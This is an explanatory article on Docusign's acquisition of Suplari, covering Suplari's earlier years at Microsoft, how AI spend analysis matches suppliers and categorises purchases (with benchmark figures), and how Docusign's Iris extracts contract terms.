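# Docusign's acquisition of Suplari, a company that analyzes corporate spending with AI

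## The deal and Suplari's earlier sale to Microsoft

Docusign is an American software company that became known for electronic signatures, which are legally recognized signatures made on a computer or phone. On November 3, 2026, it announced that it had acquired Suplari, a smaller Seattle company whose AI analyzes what large companies buy, from which suppliers and at what price. Docusign plans to combine that analysis with Intelligent Agreement Management (IAM), its platform for creating, signing, storing and analyzing contracts, according to EconoTimes' *Docusign Buys Suplari to Expand Agreement Platform's Procurement Tools* (2026). Docusign did not disclose the financial terms.

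Most large companies keep supplier contracts and payment records in separate systems, under different departments, and hardly anyone compares what was agreed with what was paid line by line. Bishop (2026) reported in *A rare second exit*, for the technology news site GeekWire, that Docusign wants to combine Suplari's technology with Iris, the AI engine behind its contract features, to find savings and flag purchases that fall outside contract terms.

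That title calls the deal a "second exit" because Microsoft had already bought Suplari in 2021. The founding team took the company back in December 2023, a little under three years before Docusign bought it.

### Signed or completed

Companies often sign an acquisition agreement weeks or months before the deal closes and ownership changes hands. In between, they get any approvals needed from regulators and shareholders. Until closing, the target still runs its own business and the deal can fall through. When the target is a small private company, the buyer and seller can sign and close on the same day.

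The first reports did not make clear whether the acquisition was complete. On November 3, EconoTimes reported that Docusign had announced it "had acquired" Suplari. A day later, Bishop wrote that Docusign "is acquiring" the company, under a headline that used the past tense.

Docusign's later wording indicates that the deal was complete by early December 2026 at the latest. On December 3, Docusign (2026) published its results for the quarter that ended on October 31 and said that it had acquired Suplari in November, according to EconoTimes' *Docusign Revenue Rises 9.6% as IAM Reaches 17.4% of Total ARR* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *DocuSign Q3 2027* (2026) gives the same month. If the past tense in the November 3 announcement was literal, the deal closed on Monday, November 2, or Tuesday, November 3, since November 1 was a Sunday. In that case, "is acquiring" looks like a journalist's ordinary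 use of the present tense rather than a sign that the deal was pending.

The timing also means that the October quarter's revenue contains nothing from Suplari, because the quarter had ended before the company changed hands.

The obvious place to look for the price is Docusign's quarterly filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator. American companies use a note in that filing to describe events that happened after the quarter closed. They have to do so only if the event is material, meaning large enough to matter to an investor, and a small acquisition by a company of Docusign's size may not be. Docusign agreed to buy Lexion, which makes AI software for contracts, for $165 million in cash, according to Fenwick, the law firm that represented Docusign. The lack of a disclosed price for Suplari only weakly suggests a smaller sum, since a buyer can have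 other reasons not to disclose a price.

### One purchase, from contract to payment

Procurement is the work of choosing suppliers, agreeing on terms with them and buying from them. A hypothetical but typical example shows what records procurement creates and why the two companies' products cover different parts of the process.

A grocery chain needs handheld barcode scanners for its stores. Its procurement team asks several makers for quotes, picks one and negotiates. They arrive at a contract with these terms:

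- Each scanner costs $400.
- After the first 1,000 scanners in a calendar year, the price drops by 8%.
- If a delivery is late, the chain gets a credit of 1% of the order's value for each week of delay.
- The contract runs for three years, then renews itself for another year unless the chain gives 90 days' notice.

Lawyers on both sides read the draft and ask for changes. Someone then uploads the final version to Docusign, which emails each signatory a request to review it. The signatories agree to do business electronically, fill in the signature fields and press a button. The service keeps a record of who signed and when, and both sides have a copy of the finished document.

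A supply contract of this kind only sets the terms for later orders. Those orders may come years later, from people who never saw the negotiation, which is a large part of why companies lose track of what they agreed to.

By October the chain has bought exactly 1,000 scanners that year and needs 400 more. An employee enters a request, a manager approves it, and the purchasing software issues a purchase order, a numbered document listing the items, quantity and price for the supplier. The software takes the price from its own item list, where somebody typed in $400 two years ago. Large companies usually keep these orders in an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, which also holds their stock records and accounts. SAP and Oracle are two of the big vendors.

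The scanners arrive two weeks late, and the supplier sends an invoice for $160,000. In accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers, a clerk or a program compares the invoice with the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery receipt. The chain ordered 400 scanners, received 400 and was billed for 400 at $400 each. The records match, so the chain pays and enters the payment in its ledger.

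Under the contract, the chain owed $144,256. The volume discount lowers the price of a scanner to $368 and the order to $147,200, and the two-week delay takes off another 2%. The chain has overpaid by $15,744. Accounts payable could not have caught this with the usual check, which compared three documents but not the contract.

In the same year, a store manager in a hurry might also buy 20 scanners from an online shop with a company card, at $450 each. This is an off-contract purchase, meaning one made outside an agreed contract or on terms that differ from it. The October order also counts because its terms differed from the contract, though it went to the right supplier through the right system. In the contract's last year, the deadline for giving notice might pass while the person who negotiated the deal is working somewhere else. The chain would then stay bound to the old terms even if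 a rival maker had become cheaper.

Companies can miss discounts, credits and renewals after signing a supplier agreement because no one tracks the terms, according to PYMNTS's *Docusign's AI Reads Signed Contracts to Find Missed Savings* (2026). The scanner figures don't indicate how much money companies typically lose this way.

### Which company sees which records

| Stage | Record it leaves | Where the record usually sits | Which product works on it |
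|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing terms | Signed contract, later amendments, a log of who signed and when | Contract storage | Docusign IAM |
| Ordering | Purchase order | Purchasing or ERP system | Suplari |
| Billing | Invoice | Accounts payable or ERP system | Suplari |
| Paying | Ledger entry or card transaction | Accounting system, card statements | Suplari |

Docusign started with the signing of agreements and has since expanded into the steps before and after it. EconoTimes noted in its report on the deal that in April 2024 Docusign described a broader range of products, called IAM, covering drafting an agreement, signing it and the work that follows. Docusign's *Turning Contracts Into the Engine of Business* describes IAM as a platform that cuts manual work and moves agreements faster from draft to signature, for sales and personnel departments as well as procurement. A grocery chain that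 uses IAM can search its scanner contract for the discount and the notice period, but that doesn't tell it how many scanners it has bought.

Spend analysis starts with a company's payment records, sorting them to show what the company buys, from whom and at what price. For the grocery chain, it would add up the scanner orders from all the stores, work out that two differently spelled names in the ledger belong to one supplier, and find the 20 scanners bought on a card at $450. The chain could then use its yearly total to negotiate. But spend analysis wouldn't find the missing $15,744, because the ledger shows a steady price of $400 and a supplier that appears to have been paid on the agreed terms.

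The commercial reason for the acquisition is to combine contract and payment data, because each lacks information needed to make use of the other. In this example, the discount appears only in the contract, and the 1,001st scanner appears only in the payments.

The two are less separate than they appear in the table. Before it bought Suplari, Docusign already managed contracts with suppliers and offered connections to customers' ERP and spend-management software. Docusign says those connections bring information from agreements into the systems where people make purchases. Suplari's business depends on taking records out of those systems and analyzing them. This suggests that Docusign already had some of the connections it needed and bought Suplari for its analysis.

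### Suplari's years inside Microsoft

Jeff Gerber says in a statement from Suplari (2023) that he founded the company in 2017 to connect businesses' data with AI and find ways for them to run better. Nikesh Parekh, another founder and a former chief executive, writes in an undated account on Suplari's website that large companies spread their financial and purchasing records over more than a dozen systems, including Oracle, SAP and Workday, and that most of this data goes unread. Suplari would connect this data and use AI to help managers and analysts with the decisions they find hardest.

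That product needed connections to all the big ERP systems and to the software that handles a purchase from request to payment. This brought Suplari into contact with Microsoft, which sells such software under the name Dynamics. The two companies were partners for about two years. Parekh said Dynamics had "almost zero AI" at the time, though he was explaining why Microsoft wanted his startup and may have overstated it. Microsoft offered to buy Suplari during the pandemic, and the sale closed in 2021. The stated goal was to build Suplari's AI findings into some of the products in Dynamics 365, the current version of Microsoft's business suite.

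Neither founder mentions much progress toward that goal. Parekh names no Dynamics product that includes Suplari, and the 2023 statement describes the integration only as something Microsoft had set out to do. Parekh's explanation for why the integration stalled has two parts.

One explanation is that Microsoft's priorities changed. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, little more than a year after the sale, and Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, committed heavily to Copilot, the AI assistant it meant to put into all its products. Parekh writes that from that month on, Microsoft directed all its investment in new products to Copilot. He gives no figures, and "all" may be an exaggeration for a company of that size, but it is easy to believe that a small procurement product lost out on funding.

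The other part is the work required to belong to Microsoft. To succeed there, a product had to be ready for push-button installation in 400 or 500 data centers around the world. Suplari needed something close to a rewrite to meet Microsoft's rules on security, compliance and deployment at that scale. Its engineers faced years of work that would have given customers nothing new. By Parekh's count, 40 to 50 of Microsoft's most strategic accounts had come to rely on Suplari in their finance and procurement work, and they wanted a better product.

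### The buyback

On December 12, 2023, Suplari announced that its founders had completed the separation. Microsoft kept a minor stake in the new company. The statement gave no price for this transaction either.

According to both accounts, Microsoft made the decision to part with Suplari, although the phrase "bought it back" suggests that the founders initiated the deal. In the 2023 statement, Microsoft is said to have concluded that Suplari could reach its full potential as a separate company, a common explanation when companies give up a business. Parekh says that Microsoft reached this conclusion and the founders agreed. Given his story about Copilot, the plainest interpretation is that Microsoft no longer wanted to pay for the integration it had bought Suplari to achieve, and that the people who had built the product were the obvious buyers. Neither account comes from Microsoft, and both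 come from people with an interest in presenting the split as friendly. If the count of 40 to 50 large customers is roughly right, the product had not failed with its users.

Gerber, who had run Suplari inside Microsoft as its general manager, became chief executive. Mark Jancola joined from Conversica, another AI company, as chief technology officer and also took charge of looking after customers. Claude Mullins, who had led sales before Microsoft bought Suplari, returned to that job. Gerber's new aim for the company was to build a procurement system using generative AI, the kind of AI that writes text and answers questions. The system would handle financial workflows as well as produce findings for people to read.

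In his account, written after the split, Parekh also argues that independence is a structural advantage. He says AI changes so fast that nobody knows what a successful product will look like, and that small companies can keep experimenting close to their customers while large ones struggle to organize around any single bet. He stayed on as an adviser. When he wrote the account, the founding team still owned the company, with Microsoft as a minority shareholder. If Microsoft kept its stake until November 2026, it will have received a share of whatever Docusign paid.

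### A second parent

The sale to Docusign fits poorly with that argument, since Suplari is again a small part of a bigger company. How poorly it fits depends on which of Parekh's two complaints one takes more seriously.

The complaint about data centers probably matters less this time. Docusign is a large software company, but it isn't a hyperscaler, one of the few firms, including Microsoft, that run data centers across the world and rent them out. Suplari will have to meet Docusign's security and compliance rules, but Docusign is unlikely to require push-button deployment to hundreds of sites, as a hyperscaler would.

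The complaint about priorities applies more easily to Docusign, because any parent company can change its mind. But Suplari starts from a better position this time. At Microsoft, it served one business suite among a great many products, and it had no claim on funding when a bigger idea came along. Docusign is focusing on IAM, and Suplari supplies something IAM lacks. As long as Docusign wants to sell contract software to procurement departments, it has a reason to keep funding the analysis of their spending.

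Suplari grew by connecting to whatever systems a company used, and customers could buy it no matter which vendor stored their contracts. But Docusign gains most from customers who keep their contracts in IAM. An existing customer that uses Suplari with its SAP records and stores its contracts with a Docusign competitor will want to know whether it can keep doing both.

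## How AI turns payment records into a picture of spending

People enter purchases into a company's systems to get an order delivered or a bill paid, not to help an analyst later add up what the company spent on barcode scanners. Most of the work in spend analysis goes into making that sum possible, and only the last step is looking for savings.

Suppose the grocery chain also has stores in Canada. Five of its records for one month might look like this:

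| Record | Source | Supplier as written | Description | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ERP system, US stores | Halden Devices Inc | HNDHLD SCNR | $40,000 |
| B | ERP system, Canadian stores | HALDEN DEVICES INCORPORATED | Barcode reader, handheld | C$56,000 |
| C | Company card | HDI*ORDER 5512 | (blank) | $1,200 |
| D | ERP system, US stores | Halden Services Inc | Freezer repair | $3,100 |
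| E | Expense report | Corner Stationery | Label rolls | $85 |

Records A, B and C all come from the scanner maker, Halden Devices. A and B are for 100 scanners each, and C is for spare batteries that a store manager bought with a company card. Halden Services is an unrelated company that repairs freezers.

### Collecting the records

This step combines exports from each system that holds purchase records into one table with the same columns for every line. Usually, a program called a connector copies new records from the source system. Suplari has ready-made connectors for SAP, Oracle, NetSuite, the purchasing software Coupa and the expense software Concur. Customers can also send it Excel, CSV, Word and PDF files.

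A connector that stops is an obvious failure, but a missing source is harder to spot. If the chain never connects its card statements, record C is absent and nothing in the total shows it. An upgrade can also rename a field, and the connector may then keep copying a column whose contents have changed. Suplari considers this worse than a connector that stops, because nobody notices until a report looks wrong.

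Suplari offers an AI agent called Data Assistant for this work. An AI agent carries out a task in several steps using other software. Data Assistant works out what each incoming file contains, converts the data to Suplari's format, monitors the source systems for changes and updates the connectors. "Connectors always break," Suplari's chief executive, Jeff Gerber, said at the launch. The agent also repairs common faults, such as a missing account code or an invoice with no purchase order number. In ambiguous cases, it sends a person a specific question by email, Slack or Teams and applies the answer from then on.

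Automatic repairs can also be wrong. If the agent fills in the wrong business unit, the connector keeps running and the report looks normal, so the error can go unnoticed. Suplari records every run and every automatic fix, which helps a customer trace an error once someone suspects it. The launch announcement gives no figure for how often the repairs are right.

### Cleaning currencies, dates and duplicates

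Cleaning turns the combined table into lines that a program can add up and compare. At an exchange rate of C$1.40 to the US dollar, record B is worth $40,000, the same as record A. If the program ignores the currency, the Canadian stores seem to pay 40% more for every scanner, and the later search for price differences will turn up a false saving. Dates also need a common format, because one system may write October 4 as 10/04 and another as 04/10, and confusing the two moves the purchase by about six months.

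Duplicates are harder because one purchase leaves several records. If an employee spends $85 on a company card and also files an expense report for it, the $85 appears twice. An order, its invoice and its ledger entry are three records of one cost. Programs link these records through shared identifiers, such as an order number printed on the invoice. Where the identifier is missing, they have to compare supplier, date and amount. If the matching rules are too loose, a program can delete one of two similar orders that different stores placed on the same day, and if they are too strict, it can count the same invoice twice.

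Suplari keeps the original currency on each transaction and converts it using either the exchange rate at a point in time or the average rate over a period. The choice affects the results because daily rates can make a price set in Canadian dollars seem to rise in U.S. dollars when the supplier hasn't changed it.

### Matching suppliers

Supplier matching uses the names and other details on each record to identify which records refer to the same supplier. For the grocery chain, it should group A, B and C under one supplier and keep D and E separate.

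The simplest method is to apply rules, such as treating two records with the same tax number as one supplier. Suplari starts this way, comparing tax numbers, addresses and DUNS numbers, the nine-digit identifiers that the data company Dun & Bradstreet assigns to businesses. Exact identifiers rarely produce a false match, but many records lack them. A card statement usually shows only a short string like the one in record C.

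The next method scores how alike two names look. *Beyond Traditional Algorithms* (Azqueta-Gavaldon and Ramos Cosgrove, 2025), a study from Spain's central bank, describes the usual measures. Levenshtein distance counts how many characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Jaccard similarity divides the number of words two texts share by the number of distinct words across the two.

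Both measures do badly on the Halden records. Turning "Halden Devices Inc" into "Halden Services Inc" takes two edits, while turning it into "Halden Devices Incorporated" takes nine, so the wrong company looks closer than the right one. Jaccard similarity scores both pairs 0.5, because each pair shares two of four distinct words. A program can fix this case by removing "Inc" and "Incorporated" before it compares the names, but it would then confuse separate companies in the same group whose names differ only in their legal form. No measure of spelling will connect "HDI" with "Halden Devices".

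A trained classifier learns from pairs of records that people have labeled as the same or different. From those labels, it learns how much weight to give to name similarity, address, identifiers and other clues. It then scores each new pair, and the operator chooses the score above which a pair counts as a match. A large language model can judge whether two records refer to the same company without this training, using what it learned in its general training about abbreviations, former names and foreign spellings.

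Comparing every pair of supplier records is impractical at scale, because five records make 10 pairs but 100,000 make about 5 billion. Systems therefore begin with blocking, a quick search that keeps only pairs with something in common, such as a run of letters or a phone number. If blocking discards the pair A and C because their names share too little, the better method that follows never compares them.

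The program then combines linked pairs into groups. If it links A to B and B to D, it will normally put all three together, even if A and D scored poorly as a pair. A single wrong link between a group of 40 records and an unrelated group of 60 can therefore create 2,400 false pairs.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a matching system works. Precision is the share of the matches it reports that are correct, and recall is the share of all true matches that it finds.

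A program that relies on spelling might group A, B and D and leave C and E ungrouped. This produces three pairs, A–B, A–D and B–D. Only A–B is right, so precision is one third. The true pairs are A–B, A–C and B–C, and the program found one of them, so recall is also one third.

Accuracy makes the same result look better, because the system also correctly kept five pairs apart and so classified six of the 10 pairs correctly. With thousands of suppliers, almost every possible pair is a non-match, and a system that never matched anything would be more than 99% accurate. Researchers therefore often report F1, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). F1 is high only if both are high, and here it is one third.

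The two kinds of error cause different problems for a buyer. Low recall splits a supplier's total into pieces, so the chain negotiates as if it were a smaller customer than it is. Low precision attributes freezer repairs to a scanner maker, which would later lead the chain to check those repairs against the wrong contract.

### How well matching works in tests

*Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges* (Huang, Pei and Wang, 2026) reports the test closest to card purchases. Huang works at the card company Mastercard. The researchers gave language models 2,000 payment descriptions that experts had labeled, with around 20 candidate merchants for each. The models had to pick the right merchant or answer that none fit, which was correct in 696 cases. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, the model in the deployed system, reached 95.9% precision and 90.6% recall. Anthropic's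 Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 97.8% and 95.9%.

Huang and colleagues also tried accepting an answer only when two smaller models agreed. The models chose the same merchant 938 times and were wrong in five of those cases. They agreed that there was no match 695 times and were wrong in 46. Agreement that there is no match is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement on a supplier, and a company that treats every unmatched record as a new supplier will build up duplicates. Letting a model reason for longer brought no clear improvement and made it 1.8 to 5 times slower.

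Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *OpenSanctions Pairs*. They released 755,540 labeled pairs from sanctions lists, company registers and similar sources, and tested several methods on samples of them. The existing matcher, a trained formula that weighs 18 clues, found 99.4% of the true matches. But its precision was 84.5%, and the published error counts imply that it accepted about six in 10 of the non-matching pairs. Its operators had set a low threshold so that analysts would see every possible match. OpenAI's GPT-4o found 99.1% of the true matches with 98.8% precision.

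In one pair from that dataset, two men on a Pakistani list have the same name but different fathers and national ID numbers. The older matcher gave too much weight to names and scored the pair at 0.98 out of 1. The language models instead missed matches between names in different alphabets, and they sometimes treated a one-day difference in dates as proof that two records were unrelated.

The scores would probably be lower on a supplier list. Only 23% of the pairs involve companies or other organizations. Another third are matches that the database created automatically after an analyst merged two related records, and these raise every method's score. Because 77% of the pairs are true matches, a program that labeled every pair a match would get an F1 of 87%.

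Language models don't always outperform simpler methods. *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) compared two methods on 2,194 pairs of product listings from two online shops. A rule that called two listings the same if their Jaccard similarity was at least 0.2 scored an F1 of 95.0%, and a language model scored 94.8%. Longer instructions with examples and advice on product codes lowered the model's score to 91.4%. The rule was wrong on 105 pairs and the model on 108, but both were wrong on only 41, so having a person check the pairs on which they disagreed could avoid most of the errors.

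| Test | Records | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Payment descriptions | GPT OSS 120B, as deployed | 95.9% | 90.6% |
| Huang and colleagues | Payment descriptions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.8% | 95.9% |
| Smith and colleagues | People, companies and other entities | Trained formula | 84.5% | 99.4% |
| Smith and colleagues | People, companies and other entities | GPT-4o | 98.8% | 99.1% |
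| *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* | Product listings | Shared-word rule | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* | Product listings | Language model, short instructions | 99.9% | 90.2% |

The scores don't rank methods across tests, since the records and the share of true matches differ.

The Spanish study is the only one of the four that tested company names alone, and its sample is too small to support firm conclusions. Azqueta-Gavaldon and Ramos Cosgrove used 65 cases from Portugal and concluded that chat models such as Microsoft Copilot did best, with accuracy above 93%. But those models wrongly labeled 40–80% of the non-matching cases as matches, compared with 20–40% for text similarity. Another model labeled every case a match and still scored an F1 of 95.87%, which is possible only if about 92% of the cases were true matches. That leaves around five non-matches, so a 20% error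 rate on them probably means one mistake.

In the Mastercard test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took a median of 14 seconds per payment description. At that rate, processing a million card lines one at a time would take more than five months. A company can process many in parallel, but it still pays for each one, so it makes sense to use exact identifiers first and the language model only for the rest.

Suplari also uses exact identifiers first. According to its documentation, it then uses machine learning to match suppliers whose names are spelled differently across systems. Suplari sends suspected duplicates to a person for review before merging them, and it records every merge. It also links subsidiaries to their global parent so a customer can see its total spending with a corporate group. Listing "Halden Canada" and "Halden Devices" under one parent would be useful, but matching them as one legal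 entity would be an error.

### Assigning purchases to categories

The next step is to assign each line to a category using its description, supplier, ledger account and amount. Categories form a hierarchy, or taxonomy. In an example from Suplari, facilities contains building services, which contains heating and cooling services, which contains preventive maintenance. The United Nations Standard Products and Services Code (UNSPSC), a common public taxonomy, uses eight digits for four such levels. A buyer usually needs the lower levels, because "facilities" is too broad for suppliers to bid on.

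In the older approach, consultants write rules such as "if the supplier is X and the ledger account is Y, assign category Z". These rules fail when a new supplier appears or a description is uninformative. Suplari gives "AMZN MKTP US*2K4R" as a typical card entry and "professional services rendered" as a typical invoice line. The card entry at least identifies Amazon's marketplace, but the invoice line could describe work by a lawyer or an engineer. Better text analysis won't resolve that unless it also uses the supplier's identity or other context.

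Trained classifiers learn from lines that people have already categorized. A naive Bayes classifier counts how often each word appears in each category and picks the category that best fits the words in a new line. A nearest-neighbor method finds the most similar past line and copies its category. It can compare the words themselves or their embeddings, which are lists of numbers, produced by a language model, that are similar for texts with similar meanings. A small language model can also learn the categories directly from the labeled lines.

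*Spend Classification Without Leakage* (Gupta, 2026) tested all of these on 1.26 million purchase lines from two US states. The California lines are short entries from an ERP system, with a median length of 19 characters, and fall into more than 13,000 detailed categories. The Washington lines are long product titles from Amazon's marketplace and fall into about 2,600.

Gupta's main point concerns the usual way of testing. Researchers set aside a random fifth of the lines, train on the rest and measure accuracy on the part that they set aside. But companies buy the same things again and again, so about 60% of the test lines had text that also appeared in the training data. For those lines, the classifier mostly has to remember. Gupta therefore split the scores at the most detailed level:

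| Method | California, repeated text | California, new text | Washington, repeated text | Washington, new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 56.0% | 31.9% | 84.9% | 69.4% |
| Nearest neighbor, by words | 53.0% | 29.2% | 95.9% | 73.9% |
| Nearest neighbor, by embeddings | 53.9% | 34.8% | 96.3% | 76.6% |
| Small trained language model | 54.0% | 29.6% | 92.5% | 78.5% |

On unseen short ERP entries, even the best method was right only about a third of the time. The methods did far better on the long Amazon titles. This gap between the datasets is larger than any gap between methods on the same data, so an accuracy figure means little without a description of the records it was measured on.

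The methods got barely more than half of California's repeated text right because the state's buyers often gave the same text different codes. If buyers had filed "maintenance" under plumbing 60 times and under elevators 40 times, a program using only the text could do no better than answer plumbing every time and be right 60% of the time. Gupta calculated this limit for the whole dataset. No program that reads only the description can exceed 79.4% on the California data at the most detailed level, while the limit for Washington is 98.4%. Some of the conflict in California's codes arose because the state's records kept only the first code when an order had several.

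Spending is easier to sort into broad categories than detailed ones. When Gupta kept all repeated text out of the test, naive Bayes scored 63.4% on California's broadest categories and 40.8% on the most detailed ones. A buyer therefore needs to know which category level a vendor's accuracy figure refers to.

Gupta didn't test a large language model, citing the cost of running one on so many lines. Singh and Diao reported 90% with GPT-4 on California purchase orders, but Gupta notes that this was for the broadest level and a restricted subset of the data. The larger models of 2026 would very likely do better on new text than the small one in the table, but the 79.4% limit would still apply if they were given only the description.

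Using more than the description gets around that limit. SpendSide, a product of the company Gupta runs, does this for three organizations with 920,927 purchase lines. It first looks for an exact match in the customer's parts list or the lines the customer has already categorized, and uses a model only for the rest. The share of lines with a category rose from about half to more than 98%, mostly because of the exact matches. SpendSide deliberately leaves roughly 12,000 lines uncategorized because the evidence is inconclusive and a guess would look just like a fact in the final report.

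On the leftover lines, the model did about as well as expected from the public tests. In one month, reviewers accepted 351 (32.4%) of the 1,084 suggestions they judged. Gupta evaluated his own product and nobody has checked these figures independently, but a vendor would be unlikely to invent such a low acceptance rate to impress customers.

Suplari describes a similar mix of methods. Its software reads invoice descriptions, uses machine learning to match suppliers to categories, and applies rules that take account of context. Each customer gets its own set of categories. Every result comes with a confidence score and the rule or model output behind it, and authorized users can override the result. People check the lines that fall below a confidence threshold, typically 3–5% of the total by Suplari's count, or 30,000 to 50,000 lines for a company with a million.

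People review only the lines with low confidence scores, so a line with a wrong category and a high score goes straight into the reports. The protection that review gives therefore depends on how often high-scoring lines are wrong, which the share of lines reviewed doesn't measure.

### Searching for savings

The next step takes a table of purchases in one currency, with one name per supplier and a category for each line, and produces a list of findings for a buyer to look into.

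To find price differences, a program groups purchases of the same item, divides each amount by the quantity and compares the unit prices. The 20 scanners that a store manager bought at $450 each cost $1,000 more in total than they would have at the usual $400. The comparison needs a clear item, quantity and unit on every line. Otherwise, the program could compare the price of a box of 10 batteries with that of a single battery, or treat scanners with and without a three-year warranty as the same purchase. In SpendSide, Gupta reports that an unusable column at one of the three organizations left only 53 of 12,266 candidate items fit for a like-for-like price comparison.

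Suplari says it adjusts prices for volume discounts, bundles, service differences and contract terms before comparing them, and that it flags outliers and price increases without a clear justification. It can also check invoices against negotiated rates if it has the contract data. Before Microsoft bought the company, Suplari offered a module for searching millions of order lines by unit price, quantity and location.

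Overlapping suppliers are easier to find. The program lists the suppliers in each category and shows where several stores buy similar things from different firms. A company might get a better price by giving all the business to one of them. This search depends heavily on the earlier steps, since a supplier listed under three names looks like three suppliers, and a wrong category can make two unrelated firms look like competitors. Even a correct finding may not save money, because companies sometimes keep a second supplier in case the first fails.

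To find unusual changes, or anomalies, the program compares each supplier, item or store with its own past. If the chain usually spends $3,000 a month on freezer repairs and then spends $15,000, the program flags it. The cause could be a billing error or a hot summer. A steady overcharge, such as the chain's missed scanner discount, produces no anomaly.

Precision also tends to be low when problems are rare. Suppose the chain has 100,000 purchase lines in a month, 50 of which contain a real overcharge. A program flags 1,000 lines and catches 40 of the 50. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 4%, so employees have to open an average of 25 alerts to find one overcharge. If the average overcharge is $20, they will soon stop checking the alerts.

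Suplari lists AI agents for this step as well. One monitors spending for anomalies, explains what drives them and escalates those that need action. Another looks for chances to renegotiate or combine purchases and ranks them by value and feasibility. A third looks for small, scattered suppliers that a customer could consolidate, and it can start a request for bids or update a purchasing catalog once a person approves. Users can also ask questions in plain language or choose from more than 175 ready-made analyses, according to Suplari.

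These descriptions make clear what the agents are for, but they don't include precision or recall, so a buyer can't tell from them how many alerts are useful. They also leave out how much of the work a language model does and how much is ordinary arithmetic on clean data. For price differences, most of the work may well be arithmetic.

### Suplari's advertised results

Suplari advertises that it assigns categories at the third level of the taxonomy or deeper with at least 95% accuracy within 30 days, and 97–98% after a year. It compares this with 75–85% for rules on well-structured purchases. It doesn't say which customers' data it measured, how large the sample was or who decided which categories were correct.

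Suplari's 95% accuracy figure could be right despite Gupta's much lower scores, because Suplari uses supplier names, ledger accounts and other context, and a customer's own taxonomy may have only 50–150 categories at the third level. But the software could reach 95% and still do poorly on new purchases. If 90% of lines are repeats and it classifies 99% of them correctly, it needs only about 60% accuracy on the rest to reach 95% overall. The figure also depends on whether Suplari counts lines or dollars. On the California data, a program that reads only descriptions can correctly classify at most 79.4% of lines but 97.4% of dollars, because a few enormous contracts dominate the dollar total.

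Suplari advertises a unified view of spending in two to three weeks on one page, but elsewhere it gives 90 days for visibility and a first return, saying it prefers an honest estimate to one that assumes ideal conditions. The longer figure seems safer to plan around.

Customer results are similarly hard to check. Suplari's *Customer Stories* has three headline figures:

- BT Sourced, the purchasing arm of the British telecom company BT, identified £8.7 million in savings and cut its analysis time by 68%.
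- MediaNews Group, an American newspaper publisher, saved $3 million.
- The retailer Nordstrom saved $3 million, a return of 375 times its investment.

The full accounts on Suplari's *Shifting Procurement from Analytics to Action* describe how the three companies use the product but include none of these figures. The BT headline also refers to savings the company "identified". To pay less, a company still has to renegotiate a price or change a supplier, and some of those attempts fail.

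The Nordstrom figure is hard to believe as written. If $3 million was a return of 375 times, Nordstrom paid about $8,000, very little for software that analyzes a national retailer's spending. The writer may have meant 375%, which would imply a cost of roughly $600,000 to $800,000, depending on how one calculates the return. Suplari also attributes nearly the same remarks about people, processes and tools to an executive at BT and another at Nordstrom, so at least one attribution may be an editing mistake.

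The customers' accounts of daily use are more convincing. Cyril Pourrat, BT's chief procurement officer, told Suplari that a spending query took two clicks and two seconds, compared with 20 minutes in BT's previous database. Jeff Ball of MediaNews Group described using the software to ask why one group of business units paid five or 10 times more than others for the same product or service. Suplari chose to feature both customers, but they describe ordinary tasks that this kind of software should be able to do.

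User ratings suggest that customers are satisfied, but they don't measure accuracy or savings. Suplari advertises a rating of 4.8 out of 5 from the review site of Gartner, a technology research firm, while Gartner's *Suplari* listing shows 4.6.

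## How Docusign's AI reads contracts

To check Halden's invoices against the grocery chain's volume discount, a program needs the discount's terms as data: 8% off, after 1,000 scanners, within a calendar year. Turning contract text into such data is called term extraction, and it is one of the main functions of Docusign's Iris.

### From file to record

Docusign stores signed contracts in Agreement Manager, a part of IAM that it used to call Navigator. Every agreement a customer signs through its Docusign account goes there, and the customer can upload older ones, as Jacobsen explains in *How to Turn Agreement Data into Actionable Insights with Docusign IAM*. For a large archive, a program copies the files to storage that Docusign manages on Microsoft's cloud, then marks the batch as complete so processing can start. According to a Docusign FAQ (2026), the customer can see which documents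 succeeded and which failed. Someone should check that list, because later searches will miss any contract that failed to load.

Iris then needs the text. A contract written on a computer and signed electronically usually contains its text as characters, but an old paper contract may survive only as a scanned image. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns the image into text, but it can mistake an 8 for a 3 or run two columns of a price list together. Workday's *Reference*, the documentation for a competing contract product, describes a label that rates the OCR quality of each English-language document as high, medium or low. A buyer can use such a label to decide which extracted prices to check against the original.

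IAM also identifies the parties to a contract automatically and determines what type of document it is. Customers can add their own document types by writing a short description of each, which the model uses to decide which files belong. Jacobsen's example is a master supply agreement, the same type of contract as the one for the scanners. The type determines which custom terms the software looks for, so if it assigns the wrong type, it can look for the wrong terms.

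Extra copies of contracts also cause problems. In May 2026, Docusign was testing a feature that finds exact duplicates by comparing text, form fields and images, including signatures. Exact matching would keep both an unsigned draft and the final contract, because at least their signatures differ. The draft may contain a price that the supplier never accepted.

### Extracting the terms

Jacobsen's master supply agreement lists 16 fields for the software to fill in. Seven are standard, such as the effective date, the payment terms and the notice period for ending the contract. The other nine are the customer's own, including a delivery deadline and a purchasing document number. None of the 16 is for a unit price, a volume discount or a credit for late delivery. Jacobsen writes that IAM also extracts pricing terms, but the scanner discount consists of several linked numbers, and the grocery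 chain would probably have to define fields for them.

A developer can describe a custom field to Iris, Docusign's AI, in a configuration file, with samples of the wording and the right answer for each. Someone who doesn't program can instead highlight the wording in a few contracts and let Iris look for it in the rest, as Pearson describes in *Answer Questions About Your Business with Custom Extractions from Your Contracts*. In Pearson's example, a procurement team wants to know which software suppliers promise a minimum uptime and owe credits when they miss it.

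Once a customer switches on a new field, Iris fills it in for every newly signed agreement. Someone has to choose which existing agreements to process again. If the grocery chain adds a field for late-delivery credits and nobody selects last year's contracts, a search for those credits will return only suppliers with newer contracts, and the results may not look incomplete.

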